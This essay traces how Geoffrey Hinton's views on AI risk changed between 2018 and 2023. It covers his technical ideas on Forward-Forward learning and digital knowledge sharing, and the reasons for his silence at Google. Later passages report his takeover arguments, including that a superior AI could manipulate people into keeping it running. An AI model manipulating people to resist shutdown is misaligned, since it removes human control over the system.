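Hinton gave Ford his clearest ranking of the dangers in 2018. Ford asked when an AI system, or a group of them, might be able to hold a wide-ranging two-hour conversation as well as a person can. Hinton saw a reasonable probability that this would happen in 10 to 100 years, and a very small probability that it would happen before the end of the next decade. He also saw a big probability that something else would wipe out humanity before the 100 years were up.

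He then named two existential threats he considered "much bigger than AI". One was global nuclear war, and the other was a disgruntled graduate student in a molecular biology lab who makes a virus that is extremely contagious, extremely lethal and slow to cause symptoms. "I think that's what people should be worried about, not ultra-intelligent systems," he said.

The slow onset matters because people who feel well keep meeting other people. If each carrier infects three others every five days, and symptoms take sixty days to appear, twelve rounds of infection happen before the first victim falls ill. The twelfth round alone adds about 530,000 cases (3^12). By the time doctors noticed the disease, it would be too late to isolate everyone who had it.

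This ranking is better evidence of Hinton's views than most of what he told reporters. Ford let his interviewees revise the edited text, so Hinton could have softened the passage if it misrepresented him. The ranking also clearly shows that in 2018 he thought people were worrying about the wrong thing.

Hinton's estimate of when advanced AI would arrive could produce the ranking by itself, so the ranking does not show that he had become more hopeful about control. For illustration, if nuclear war and engineered plagues together had a 0.5% chance of destroying humanity each year, the chance over fifty years would be about 22% (1 − 0.995^50). If superintelligence arrived after those fifty years, it would add nothing to that total, however small the chance of controlling it. Hinton never told Ford that people would be able to control such a system.

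But "not ultra-intelligent systems" does more than rank the dangers. People can worry about more than one danger, and extra effort does not always do the most good against the largest one. Governments had negotiated over nuclear weapons for half a century, and thousands of officials and scientists worked on epidemics. Very few people in 2018 were working on how to control a machine more intelligent than themselves, so one more researcher might well have made a bigger difference to that problem.

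Hinton also treated the virus and AI as separate dangers then. He now includes the design of new viruses among the misuses of AI. The graduate student in his 2018 warning needed years of training and access to a laboratory. An AI system that could replace much of that training would enable many more disgruntled people to make the same virus, even if the system were not ultra-intelligent and had no aims of its own.

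## How language models changed his estimate, 2020 to May 2023

GPT-3 impressed Hinton but did not alarm him. Two weeks after OpenAI published the language model in May 2020, he joked on Twitter that its "spectacular performance" suggested that the answer to life, the universe and everything was "just 4.398 trillion parameters". That number is 2^42, a reference to Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which the answer is 42. A network of that size would have 25 times as many parameters as GPT-3.

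That October he talked about the future of the field at a conference, and MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020) printed the conversation. "I do believe deep learning is going to be able to do everything," he said, meaning neural networks with many layers. He agreed that this included all of human intelligence, but he thought it would take "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" on the scale of the Transformer, especially in how networks reason. It would also take "a massive increase in scale". He said the brain had about 100 trillion synapses, which made GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, a thousand times smaller. (The exact ratio is about 570.)

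In 2016 Hinton had compared 1,000 trillion synapses in the brain with a billion parameters in neural networks, a millionfold gap. By 2020 networks had grown 175-fold and he had lowered his figure for the brain tenfold, so the gap had shrunk by a factor of 1,750. He had argued that human-level AI needed a network as big as the brain, and by that argument it was now much closer. GPT-3 was a little over nine doublings short, so if networks doubled in size every two years, they would match the brain in about 2038. Hinton did not make this calculation in the interview and gave no date.

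Hinton said GPT-3 must understand a lot to write the text it did, but it was "not quite clear how much". He found recent work at Google more convincing. It had combined fine motor control with language, so that a robot could open a drawer, take out a block and report in English that it had done so. At that point, Hinton said, "it's hard to say it doesn't understand what it's doing".

Nothing in the printed interview concerns danger. When the interviewer asked for his most contrarian view on the future of AI, Hinton joked that his contrarian views kept becoming mainstream five years later. The magazine condensed the conversation, so he may have said more on stage, but if he had been preoccupied with an AI takeover, he would probably have mentioned it in answer to that question. He was more confident in deep learning than he had been in 2017, when he wanted to throw backpropagation away and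 start again. In 2020 he wanted to add to deep learning and no longer talked about replacing it.

### Learning without a backward pass

Hinton still wanted to know how the brain learns, and he doubted that it used backpropagation. The method requires a network to store the activity of every unit as it processes an input, then send error signals back through the same connections. Neuroscientists have found no convincing evidence that the brain does this.

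In December 2022 he published an alternative called the Forward-Forward algorithm, which replaces the backward sweep with a second forward pass. The network receives real examples, called positive data, in the first pass and fakes, called negative data, in the second. Each layer learns to give the real examples a high score, which Hinton called "goodness", and the fakes a low one. A later paper by other researchers, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), describes how each layer does this by adjusting its own connections, with no error signal from the layers above.

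In one test, Hinton used pictures of handwritten digits with a label written into the edge of each. A 7 with the label "7" was a positive example, and the same 7 with the label "1" was a negative one. The network could not separate them using the digit alone or the label alone, so it had to learn which digits went with which labels. To classify a new digit, Hinton ran it through the network with each of the ten labels and chose the label that gave the highest goodness.

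Goodness is usually the sum of the squares of the activities *y* of the units in the layer. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) gives the layer's estimate of the probability *p* that its input is real as

*p* = σ(Σ*y*² − θ),

where θ is a threshold and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take a layer of two units with a threshold of 3. If the correctly labelled 7 produces activities of 1 and 2, its goodness is 5 and *p* is σ(2), or 0.88. If the wrongly labelled 7 produces 1 and 1, its goodness is 2 and *p* is σ(−1), or 0.27. The layer is right both times but not certain, so it keeps learning. A connection that carries an input *x* to an active unit with activity *y* changes by

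+2ε(1 − *p*)*xy* on positive data and −2ε*p**xy* on negative data,

where ε is a small step size. Everything in these two expressions is available inside the layer. Before passing its activities on, the layer scales them to a standard overall size. Otherwise the next layer could simply check whether the total was large and copy the verdict without learning anything.

The two passes resemble the waking and sleeping phases of the Boltzmann machine, which Hinton had invented forty years earlier, and he again speculated that the brain might do its negative learning during sleep. On the handwritten digits, the algorithm got 1.36% wrong after 60 rounds of training, and backpropagation needed about 20 rounds to do as well. Hinton did not expect Forward-Forward to replace backpropagation where electricity was plentiful. More than three years later, *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward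 Learning* still found that backpropagation performed better.

### Computers that die

Hinton wanted such an algorithm partly for a new kind of hardware. A digital computer spends a lot of energy keeping every transistor exactly on or exactly off, so that the same program runs identically on any copy of the machine. Hinton's alternative was an analog computer, which represents numbers as physical quantities. To multiply an activity by a connection strength, it applies a voltage representing the activity to a component whose conductance is set to the strength, and the resulting current is the product. Currents that meet in a wire add up by themselves. This takes very little power, and the components can be cheap because no two of them need to be alike.

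But what one such machine learns is of no use to another. Suppose a component passes 10% more current than its setting implies, so a learned setting of 0.50 works as 0.55. On a second machine, whose component passes 20% less than it should, the same setting works as 0.40. Errors like that in every connection would ruin the network. The learned settings "are only useful for that specific hardware instance", Hinton wrote in a passage that *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes. He called this mortal computation because the knowledge dies with the machine that learned it. Backpropagation is a poor fit for these machines because it needs an accurate model of what each component does, which Forward-Forward can do without.

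Hinton presented mortal computers in a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He expected "a completely different type of computer, not for a few years", as VentureBeat (2022) reported, and did not think it would replace digital computers. Benzon (2022) quotes ZDNet's account of the talk, in which Hinton said that computer scientists disliked giving up the separation of software and hardware because it was "one of their foundational principles".

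The date of the keynote helps show when he changed his mind. In a later interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he said he had always believed that making digital AI work more like the brain would make it smarter, until he "suddenly realized" that it had something much better. In the December 2022 keynote he was still recommending brain-like machines to people who could build them. This supports his recollection, but not conclusively, because low power use was a large part of their appeal. He could have wanted a machine that runs on 30 watts without thinking it would be the smartest.

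### What identical copies can do

Mortal computers use little power, but they have a serious drawback that came to matter more to Hinton. A younger machine can learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs. In the abstract of his May 2023 lecture, which CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) reproduces, he called this kind of education "a slow and painful process". People also have to learn from each other this way. A physicist who understands quantum mechanics cannot give a friend the relevant synapses, and has to produce sentences until the friend's brain changes enough to produce similar ones.

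Identical digital networks can share the parameters themselves. Suppose two copies of a network both have a connection of strength 0.50. Training on medical journals would raise the strength by 0.04 in one copy, and training on court judgments would lower it by 0.02 in the other. The copies average the two changes, and both set the connection to 0.51. After doing this for every connection, each copy has learned from documents that only the other was trained on.

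Averaging works because of a simple fact about derivatives. If *E*₁ to *E*ₙ are the errors of *n* copies on their separate documents, then

(1/*n*) × Σ(−η ∂*E*ₖ/∂*w*) = −η × ∂/∂*w* [(1/*n*) × Σ*E*ₖ].

The left side is the average of the changes that the copies compute, and the right side is the change that a single network would make after reading all the documents. So 10,000 copies can read as much in one day as a single copy could read in 27 years. Hinton told the BBC it was as if there were 10,000 people and "whenever one person learned something, everybody automatically knew it" (Taylor, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*).

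The copies have to be identical because each parameter must do the same job in every copy. Two people's synapses don't correspond in this way. Neither do the parameters of two networks that start from different random values, even if the networks become equally good at the same task, so averaging those parameters would produce nonsense.

Hinton put figures on the difference in later talks and interviews. In an interview quoted by CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies of a network with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" each time they share. Notes on one of his lectures, published as *Hinton*, give his figure for people as about 100 bits per sentence. The ratio is about ten billion to one. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds would need nearly 1,600 years of nonstop speech to convey a trillion bits.

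This overstates the advantage, because many of those trillion bits are redundant. Engineers showed in 2017 that they could leave out more than 99% of them with little loss of accuracy. The advantage would still be more than ten-million-fold. A more important limit is that the sharing happens during training. According to Brown, Hinton told a conference in May 2023, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it". But the copies of ChatGPT that the public used that spring had fixed parameters, so nothing a user taught one copy reached the others unless OpenAI later trained on the conversation.

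Google's engineers had been training networks on many machines at once, and pooling the changes, since about the time Hinton joined the company. He had long seen this as a practical way to speed up training. In the winter of 2022–23 he began to see it as a way of learning that no biological brain could match, and he took language models as evidence that it mattered.

### The jokes

In April 2022, Google published a paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. The paper included PaLM's explanations of several jokes. In one joke, someone plans to fly home on 6 April, hears from their mother that their stepfather is giving a poetry reading that night, and changes the flight to 7 April. PaLM explained that the traveller wanted to avoid the reading, a motive that isn't stated in the joke.

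Hinton had predicted in 2015 that irony would be hard for computers. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that PaLM's ability to explain why a joke was funny "shocked" him, and that he concluded it "might just be a much better form of intelligence". According to Analytics Vidhya's *What Really Made Geoffrey Hinton Into an AI Doomer*, which summarises a Wired interview of May 2023, he had tried PaLM a few months earlier on a joke he had just made up. Because the joke was new, PaLM could not have found an explanation of it in its training text.

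He ran a similar test on ChatGPT in 2023. According to Rothman, Hinton had answered a Fox News interview request with "Fox News is an oxy moron", and he asked ChatGPT to explain the reply. ChatGPT first said it implied that Fox News was fake news. When Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", ChatGPT added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished. ChatGPT's need for a hint arguably weakens the example, although many people would have needed one too.

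These were informal tests by one man on a couple of jokes, and he did not say how often the models failed. Explanations of jokes are also a familiar kind of writing, so a model may write them fluently without always getting the joke. Hinton made a more general argument to Rothman. He said people dismissed language models as "glorified autocomplete", but a system has to understand what came before to be really good at predicting the next word. A model completing the sentence "Maria left the ice cream on the radiator, and when she came back it had" can guess "melted" because the word often follows "ice cream". If the writer adds that the radiator had been off all winter and the windows were open, the model has to combine several facts to give "melted" a lower probability, and training penalises it when it fails to.

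That argument shows why training rewards understanding, but not how much understanding any particular model has acquired, since shortcuts such as common word pairs also improve predictions and are easier to learn. The made-up joke is useful evidence because such shortcuts would have helped less with it.

The jokes cannot fully explain his change of mind. He had already said in 2020 that GPT-3 must understand a lot, but had drawn no alarming conclusion. He still thought then that the networks were poor imitations of the brain and would improve as they grew. In 2023 he was unsettled by how well they did at the size they had already reached.

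### A hundredth of the connections

In May 2023, Hinton estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in the brain (Hamilton, 2023, *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*). This was an informed guess, because OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4, its newest model. Despite the smaller number of connections, Hinton thought GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. A day later, according to Brown, he put it at a thousand times as much.

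If he was right, his 2016 argument about brain-sized networks was wrong, because a network with at most a hundredth of the brain's connections could already discuss medicine, law and poetry in dozens of languages. He could have shortened his timeline even without giving up that argument. A network of a trillion parameters is less than seven doublings away from 100 trillion, and at two years per doubling, networks would reach that size in about 2036. Without the argument, networks no longer had to reach any particular size first.

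By Hinton's figures, GPT-4 had a hundredth as many connections as the brain but hundreds of times more knowledge, so each connection held tens of thousands of times as much knowledge as a synapse. He suspected that the reason was a "much better learning algorithm" than the brain's. Later that year he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that a chatbot had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections", as Digital Scholarship quotes him.

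This reversed what he had believed for decades. As late as 2017 he had suspected that the brain learned better than backpropagation does. Now he thought the brain's method might be worse. *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes him telling the New York Times that what happens inside these systems may be "actually a lot better" than what happens in the brain. His years of unsuccessful searching for a learning method that the brain could use also supported this view. In the abstract of his May 2023 lecture, he wrote that backpropagation "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware".

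The comparison between GPT-4 and the brain has a weakness, though, because it counts only knowledge that people write down. About four fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps coordinate movement, and much of the rest deals with sight, hearing and the state of the body. A test of general knowledge doesn't measure whether a person can carry a full cup of tea upstairs or recognise a school friend after thirty years. If only a small part of the brain stores facts, then GPT-4 should be compared with far fewer than 100 trillion synapses.

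Hinton accepted that a system could have more knowledge than a person without being more intelligent. He told the BBC that GPT-4 "eclipses a person in the amount of general knowledge", but that at reasoning "it's not as good". He was worried because the model could already do simple reasoning and was improving quickly.

### The objection from data

GPT-4 may have known so much simply because it had read so much. By age 13, a child has heard at most about 100 million words. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on more than 2,000 times as many, and GPT-3 still wrote worse English than many 13-year-olds. If we judge learning algorithms by how much they learn from a little experience, the brain's is much better.

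Hinton himself had told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that people have a huge number of parameters for the amount of data they get. A 13-year-old has about a million synapses for every word they have heard, while GPT-3 had less than one parameter for every word it was trained on. So the brain may be good at using many connections to learn from little experience, while backpropagation is good at packing a huge amount of experience into relatively few connections. Evolution would have favoured the brain's method because human lives are short. It doesn't follow that either method is better at everything.

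In 2023 he answered that the objection compares an untrained network with a trained person. He argued that GPT-4, once trained, could learn new things very quickly. Hamilton compares this to the way a professional physicist takes in a new experimental result much faster than a high school student. If a user invents a rule for rewriting sentences and shows a trained model three examples, the model can often produce a correct fourth, needing no more examples than a person would.

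That is a good reply to the claim that these systems always learn slowly, but a weaker defence of backpropagation. The quick learning happens while the model processes the user's examples. None of its parameters change, so it does not retain the rule after the conversation. Backpropagation, which did change the parameters, needed billions of words before the model could learn this quickly.

Evolution has been shaping the human brain for hundreds of millions of years, so Hinton could add that a newborn does not start from nothing either. But the human genome holds only about 6 billion bits, one for every 16,000 synapses, so evolution could pass on the brain's layout and its method of learning but not the strength of each connection. A child learns most of what it knows from a small amount of experience, and nobody has fully explained how.

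For Hinton's fears, however, it hardly matters which method gets more from each example. A company can run thousands of copies of a network in parallel and pool what they learn, which people can't do. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, gives this as the reason why chatbots can learn "thousands of times more than any one person". This is the strongest part of his case, because the copies can together learn far more than a person even if the brain has the better learning algorithm. It depends on the copies having different things to read or do, since copies that all study the same documents learn nothing from one another.

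### Two interviews in the spring of 2023

Hinton first gave his new estimate to a large audience on CBS. He told the interviewer, Brook Silva-Braga, that "until quite recently" he had thought "general purpose AI" was 20 to 50 years away, and that he now thought it might be 20 years or less. When Silva-Braga asked whether it was silly to say five years, Hinton said that he "wouldn't completely rule that possibility out", and that a few years earlier he would have said "no way".

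CBS broadcast the interview on 25 March 2023, eleven days after OpenAI released GPT-4, but Silva-Braga had recorded it on 1 March, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2023). PaLM, ChatGPT and Hinton's thinking about digital copies must therefore have been enough to shorten his timeline, though GPT-4 later gave him better examples.

The New York Times published its interview on 1 May. By then he remembered his old estimate as longer.

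| Interview | What he used to expect | What he now expected | What it was about |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS, recorded 1 March 2023 | 20 to 50 years | 20 years or less, perhaps even five | "General purpose AI" |
| New York Times, published 1 May 2023 | "30 to 50 years or even longer" | "Obviously, I no longer think that" | AI that is smarter than people |
| Lazarus, on the day he left became public | No figure | "Maybe 20 years, maybe five years" | AI that is smarter than people |

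The ten-year difference between the two versions of the old estimate makes sense, because AI that is smarter than people should arrive later than AI that matches them. Hinton may also have been speaking loosely both times, since he gave no probability with either answer. The longer version makes his change of mind sound more dramatic. It is also closer to his 2015 estimate of "no sooner than 2070", which would have been at least 47 years away in 2023.

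The New York Times wrote that his view had changed in 2022, as Google and OpenAI built systems that used much more data. But he was still recommending brain-like computers that December, and according to the Wired interview, he experimented with PaLM only a few months before May 2023. He probably became more impressed during 2022 and reached his conclusion about the brain around the end of the year or soon after.

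He explained his new worry to the newspaper by comparing the AI of five years earlier with the AI of 2023, and said, "Take the difference and propagate it forwards." In 2018 OpenAI's first GPT had 117 million parameters and struggled to write a coherent page. Hinton had never claimed to foresee progress more than five years ahead, and for most of his career nothing frightening had been within that range.

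Hinton expressed only mild concern about AI takeover in the CBS interview. When Silva-Braga asked whether he shared the worry that nobody knows what a system much smarter than people would do, he said "I do a bit," then turned to political systems and Vladimir Putin, who he thought would use lethal autonomous weapons "right away" if he had them. In 2016, he had likewise answered a question about domination by AI by talking about bad people. Asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he laughed and said it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent". He added that this outcome was "not inconceivable" and that people could try to develop AI in a way that avoided it, but that this needed everybody to be sensible.

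Several news articles quoted "not inconceivable" without the rest of the answer. In response, a reader of the forum LessWrong posted the transcript as *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023* (2023) and concluded that Hinton seemed more concerned about bad actors misusing AI than about well-meaning people losing control of it. *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*, also a forum post, goes too far in calling him "largely dismissive of apocalyptic scenarios" in that interview. CBS News' *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential* (2023) quotes him as saying that computers "might be" close to coming up with ideas for improving themselves and that "We have to think hard about how you control that", though he also said that nothing of the kind would happen "in the next year or two".

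Two months later he was much blunter. Lazarus met him at his home in London ten minutes after the New York Times announced that he was leaving Google. Hinton said that he had "always kind of ignored" the threat to humanity's existence and now saw "a significant chance" of it. Pressed for a number, he borrowed an argument from Blaise Pascal. If there are two possibilities and you understand very little about either, he said, you should give each of them 50%. He rightly called this "very sloppy", because the result depends on how many possibilities you list. Someone who divided the future into extinction, enslavement and a happy life alongside AI would give each one third. His estimate expressed much the same ignorance as his "naught percent and 100 percent" in March, but he no longer laughed about it.

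Hinton also told Lazarus that he had been unable to sleep for months. If that was accurate, he was already losing sleep around the time of his CBS interview.

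## Why he did not campaign on AI takeover before 2023

Hinton probably kept a serious worry about AI takeover to himself for about five months rather than years. He was still recommending brain-like computers at NeurIPS on 1 December 2022, and the New York Times published his warning on 1 May 2023. Between those dates, he told CBS he was worried "a bit".

Hinton has corrected the assumption that Google kept him quiet, and there is very little evidence that he had wanted to speak out long before he resigned in 2023. The common account, which makes his silence much longer, grew out of his own statement that he had resigned "specifically to share his concerns", as Fortune (2023) put it. It is natural to infer from this that he could not speak while he was at the company and had wanted to for a long time.

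### What his colleagues knew

At least one colleague knew Hinton was worried before the public did. Roger Grosse, a University of Toronto professor who also works for the AI company Anthropic, "urged Hinton to speak up about his concerns", according to *Rage Against the Machine*, a December 2023 profile in Toronto Life. The profile doesn't say when Grosse did this, or whether the concerns were about takeover or misuse.

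In the same profile, Hinton said that for 50 years, up to and including "last year", he had thought the human brain would stay ahead of AI for the foreseeable future. The magazine interviewed him in September 2023, so he meant 2022. Grosse could have urged him to speak out earlier, when Hinton still thought the danger remote, but the winter or spring of 2023 is much more likely.

Aaron Brindle, who had long handled Hinton's press at Google, also knew in advance. He gently warned Hinton that joining the people who say the end is nigh might overshadow all his other achievements. According to Toronto Life, this advice was about Hinton's reputation, not Google's.

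| When | Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Conversation with Bostrom and a reporter | He doubted that people could control a more intelligent AI |
| January 2017 | Interview with Gigaom | He called takeover by evil robots a "popular fantasy" |
| 2018 | Interview with Ford | He thought people should worry about nuclear war and engineered viruses instead |
| No date given, probably early 2023 | Grosse's advice | He had concerns he had not made public |
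| Shortly before May 2023 | Brindle's advice | He was thinking of going public |
| The months before May 2023 | Lost sleep, as he told Lazarus | He was alarmed |

None of these accounts shows that Hinton was privately alarmed about takeover early on. The 2015 conversation comes closest, but a journalist was present, and The New Yorker published it that year.

Hinton's interviews in 2017 and 2018 are evidence against the idea that he had long worried about AI takeover in private. An employee who feels unable to voice a fear can change the subject or decline to answer, but Hinton told people that they were worrying about the wrong thing. He much more likely meant what he said, since otherwise he would have been misleading the public about a danger to everyone while signing letters about weapons and criticising the NSA in a national newspaper.

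### A problem for later

His long timeline is the best-supported explanation, because he gave forecasts at the time and his later recollections agree with them. He told the New York Times in 2023 that "a few people" had believed AI could become smarter than people, but that he "thought it was way off", as quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. In December 2025 he told Zhao that ten years earlier he would have said a machine that could answer any question like "a not very good expert" was 30 years away. That would have been 2045, but GPT-4 could do it in 2023.

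Joshua Rothman, who had spent several days with him for The New Yorker, described his attitude on the New Yorker Radio Hour in November 2023. In earlier decades Hinton had thought it might take a hundred years to get to where AI was that autumn, so "Why worry about it?" There would be plenty of time to sort it out. (The words are Rothman's summary.)

Bostrom and Stuart Russell also thought in 2015 that human-level AI was probably decades away, but both campaigned for researchers to start work on control at once. Hinton felt no urgency because he expected a long wait, but that doesn't explain why their argument for starting early didn't persuade him. He is not known to have answered it.

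Even on his old timeline, Hinton's children would probably have lived to see general-purpose AI, though he might not have. He told CBS that until recently he had expected it in 20 to 50 years. If he held that view in 2020, he expected it between 2040 and 2070. He had adopted his two children in the 1990s, so they would be about 50 at the start of that period. In June 2025 he told Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, that he had not come to terms with what superintelligence could do to "my children's future" (transcript in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI*, 2025).

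### Slow to take it seriously

Hinton told Bartlett that he had been "quite slow to understand some of the risks". He said the danger of autonomous weapons had always been obvious, but he had recognised only a few years earlier that AI might become smarter than people, and quite soon. He said other people had seen this 20 years before the interview.

Bartlett asked Hinton how he, of all people, could have missed the danger. Hinton answered that 20 or 30 years earlier, neural networks were nowhere near as good as people at vision, language or speech, and that worrying about them getting smarter than people had seemed "silly".

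The idea is much more than 20 years old. In 1951, when Hinton was three, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control, as Toronto Life recounts. Turing had no working neural networks or other AI to study. Hinton, who counts Turing as one of the few famous scientists on his side, told Bartlett that Turing was an early believer in modelling AI on the brain and that the field would have had a very different history if he had lived.

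Hinton also knew the argument by 2015 at the latest, when he told a reporter for The New Yorker that less intelligent things had no good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. His main argument was the same in May 2023, when he explained his pessimism by saying that he knew of no "more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent things" (Royle 2023). By then he was also asking people to imagine something as far above them in intelligence as they are above a frog, and saying that keeping it off the internet would not help, because it could get people to do things just by talking to them.

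He changed his mind about how close such a machine was. Fortune reports that he told MIT Technology Review that month that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. His fullest description of the switch is in the podcast transcript, where he called it "a eureka month or two". He attributed it to ChatGPT, similar systems he had seen at Google a year earlier, a program that explained jokes, and his realisation that digital networks share knowledge far better than brains do. He told Bartlett that these together "suddenly made me very interested in AI safety".

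Hinton may have understood the argument that AI could take over for years before he felt it strongly enough to act. He told Bartlett that he could see the threat intellectually but still found it "very hard to come to terms with it emotionally". In 2015, when he dated the threat to 2070, it must have felt even more remote. Wright, who remembers him in 1983 as an "ebullient advocate" for neural networks, likewise thinks it took decades for the implications to hit Hinton "with full force".

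Hinton's profession gave him little reason to campaign sooner. Early in 2016 a Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gave its mocking Luddite Award to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". A few months later Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Hinton's research group, Google Brain, compared fear of extinction by AI to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". David Duvenaud, a colleague of Hinton's at Toronto, began to specialise in AI safety in about 2021. He told Toronto Life that he had feared this would hurt his students' job prospects and leave him with few opportunities of his own.

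Hinton had put up with decades of ridicule over neural networks and was not the sort of person to keep quiet for fear of it. He had tenure and, from 2019, a Turing Award. When Brindle brought up his reputation, he was undeterred, and he told the magazine, "I don't really care about my legacy." But busy people also use ridicule to judge which ideas they can safely ignore, and it may have affected him in this way. He also contributed to the ridicule. A student who read in 2018 that Hinton thought people should not worry about ultra-intelligent systems would have found it harder to choose Duvenaud's subject.

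### What working for Google changed

Hinton went to Google for the money. He told Bartlett that he needed several million dollars to be sure his son, who has learning difficulties, would never end up on the street. He had first tried teaching an online course, but "there was no money in that". So when he was 65, he and two students auctioned their company. The sale to Google presumably gave him the money he needed, so financial need is a poor explanation for ten years of silence.

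His departure was less dramatic than the newspapers made it sound. He told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75 and was leaving anyway. He turned 75 on 6 December 2022, so under that plan he would have left within the next year whatever he thought about AI. He gave Bartlett the same main reason and added that he was making more mistakes when he programmed, "which is very annoying".

He did choose the date so that he could speak freely. In the podcast he said this was for an MIT Technology Review conference, and six months later he told Zhao it was for the New York Times on 1 May. Both can be true, since the conference and the newspaper interview were in the same week.

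Hinton felt it was wrong to say things that would damage Google while he worked there, even if he could have got away with it. "You kind of censor yourself," he told Bartlett. By his account, Google had not told him to keep quiet. It encouraged him to stay and said he could do whatever he liked on AI safety.

This kind of loyalty is real, but it can explain only a short part of his silence. Hinton was a university professor for most of the 25 years before he joined Google, with no company to protect, and he is not known to have warned of a takeover then either. Once at Google, he put his job title on a letter to the Canadian prime minister about weapons. In 2015, a warning about machines that he expected in 2070 would not have harmed the company. By early 2023, such a warning could have harmed it a great deal. Google was hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT, and its most famous scientist was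 about to say that this kind of technology might wipe out humanity. Self-censorship is therefore most plausible in the few months for which there is evidence that he was alarmed.

Hinton's good opinion of Google may also have kept him quiet. Google had large chatbots working before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Hinton thought it had behaved responsibly by not releasing them. He told The Singju Post's interviewer, however, that Google may have been protecting its reputation, and told Zhao that it also did not want to interfere with its search business. People have less reason to alarm the public if they believe a careful company has the most advanced systems. But this belief should not have reassured him much about takeover, because keeping a chatbot from the public makes it harder to misuse but doesn't stop researchers from making its successors more intelligent.

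### Curiosity

In 2015 Hinton told Bostrom that he continued his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He later gave Fortune a more general explanation, that researchers pursue "little goals" and do not start from the question of humanity's future. A researcher can work on lowering a network's error rate for forty years without having to ask where the work as a whole is going.

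Hinton told Bartlett that he had been "kind of obsessed with work" when his children were little, and that he wished he had spent more time with them and with his second wife, who died of pancreatic cancer. The same preoccupation with work could easily have led him to neglect a danger he thought was fifty years away.

But curiosity explains why Hinton continued the research better than it explains why he didn't warn people about it. A scientist can do both, and Hinton did AI research while warning about autonomous weapons. Perhaps he loved his work and so avoided looking too closely at where it led. That is hard to test, and the way he eventually became alarmed counts against it. According to Toronto Life, his alarm began when his low-energy AI got worse as he made it more like the brain. So he reached an unwelcome conclusion because he was curious about a technical problem, and he went public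 with it within months.

### Gebru, Mitchell and Whittaker

Some of Hinton's former colleagues thought he had been silent about other things too. Timnit Gebru helped lead Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when she lost her job over a paper about the harms of large language models, including the bias they pick up from their training text (Fortune, 2023). Rolling Stone India reports that Google had asked her and her Google co-authors to remove their names from the paper. She says Google fired her, but Google disputes her account. By the end of that week, more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed an open letter supporting her (Kahn, 2020). Google fired Margaret Mitchell, another AI ethics researcher, in 2021.

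Meredith Whittaker had organised Google employees against Project Maven, the company's drone contract with the Pentagon. She left in 2019 and says Google forced her out, though Google says she chose to go. In the week Hinton announced his departure, she called his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who "didn't really show up" when Gebru, Mitchell and others took risks at much earlier stages of their careers. She said in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'* that she had not seen him at any of the rallies, or seen him publicly support the organisers when Google began to push back against them.

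Whittaker did not know Hinton well, and Hinton worked half-time and lived in Toronto, so he could have complained to the management without her hearing of it. But he did not respond when Fast Company asked him to comment. In the two answers to CNN that Fast Company quotes, he did not claim to have helped. He said that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own, and that it was easier to voice concerns "if you leave the company first".

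Hinton used "existential" to mean threatening the existence of humanity. Whittaker answered that the harms already happening to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers are existential for them. If takeover is a serious possibility, Hinton is right that it would be worse, since it would affect those people along with everyone else. Whittaker thought the threat of takeover was "largely kind of made up", and said that people could still unplug the servers. Hinton usually replies that a much more intelligent machine would persuade whoever was in charge of the plug to leave it in.

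Even if Hinton is right about all this, it does not answer Whittaker's criticism, which was about 2018 to 2021, when he did not think takeover was pressing. In 2018 he said that people should worry about other things, and as late as autumn 2020 he thought human-level AI would still take several conceptual breakthroughs. By his own views at the time, the harms Gebru wrote about were more urgent, so he can't have stayed out of her dispute to save his efforts for a graver danger.

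Whittaker also said that raising concerns works only if the people who raise them are safe, and that anyone who stays silent when a company punishes them is "tacitly endorsing" the punishment. This should matter to anyone worried about takeover, because a company that gets away with firing a researcher over a paper on bias can do the same over a paper on loss of control. Hinton says he censored himself at Google although his job was secure. A young researcher there with similar worries had much more to lose, particularly after 2020.

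Whittaker agreed with Hinton that leaving first is "easier". "If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong," she said, but she thought leaving was less effective than staying and refusing, with other employees, to do the work. The campaign against Maven supports her view, because Google gave up the contract. But Hinton's exit was effective too. Jeff Clune, an AI researcher at the University of British Columbia, told Toronto Life that it was a "thunderclap", because people rarely see someone change sides. Thousands of researchers had signed open letters earlier that year, and Duvenaud recalls that people dismissed them as "a bunch of weird nerds".

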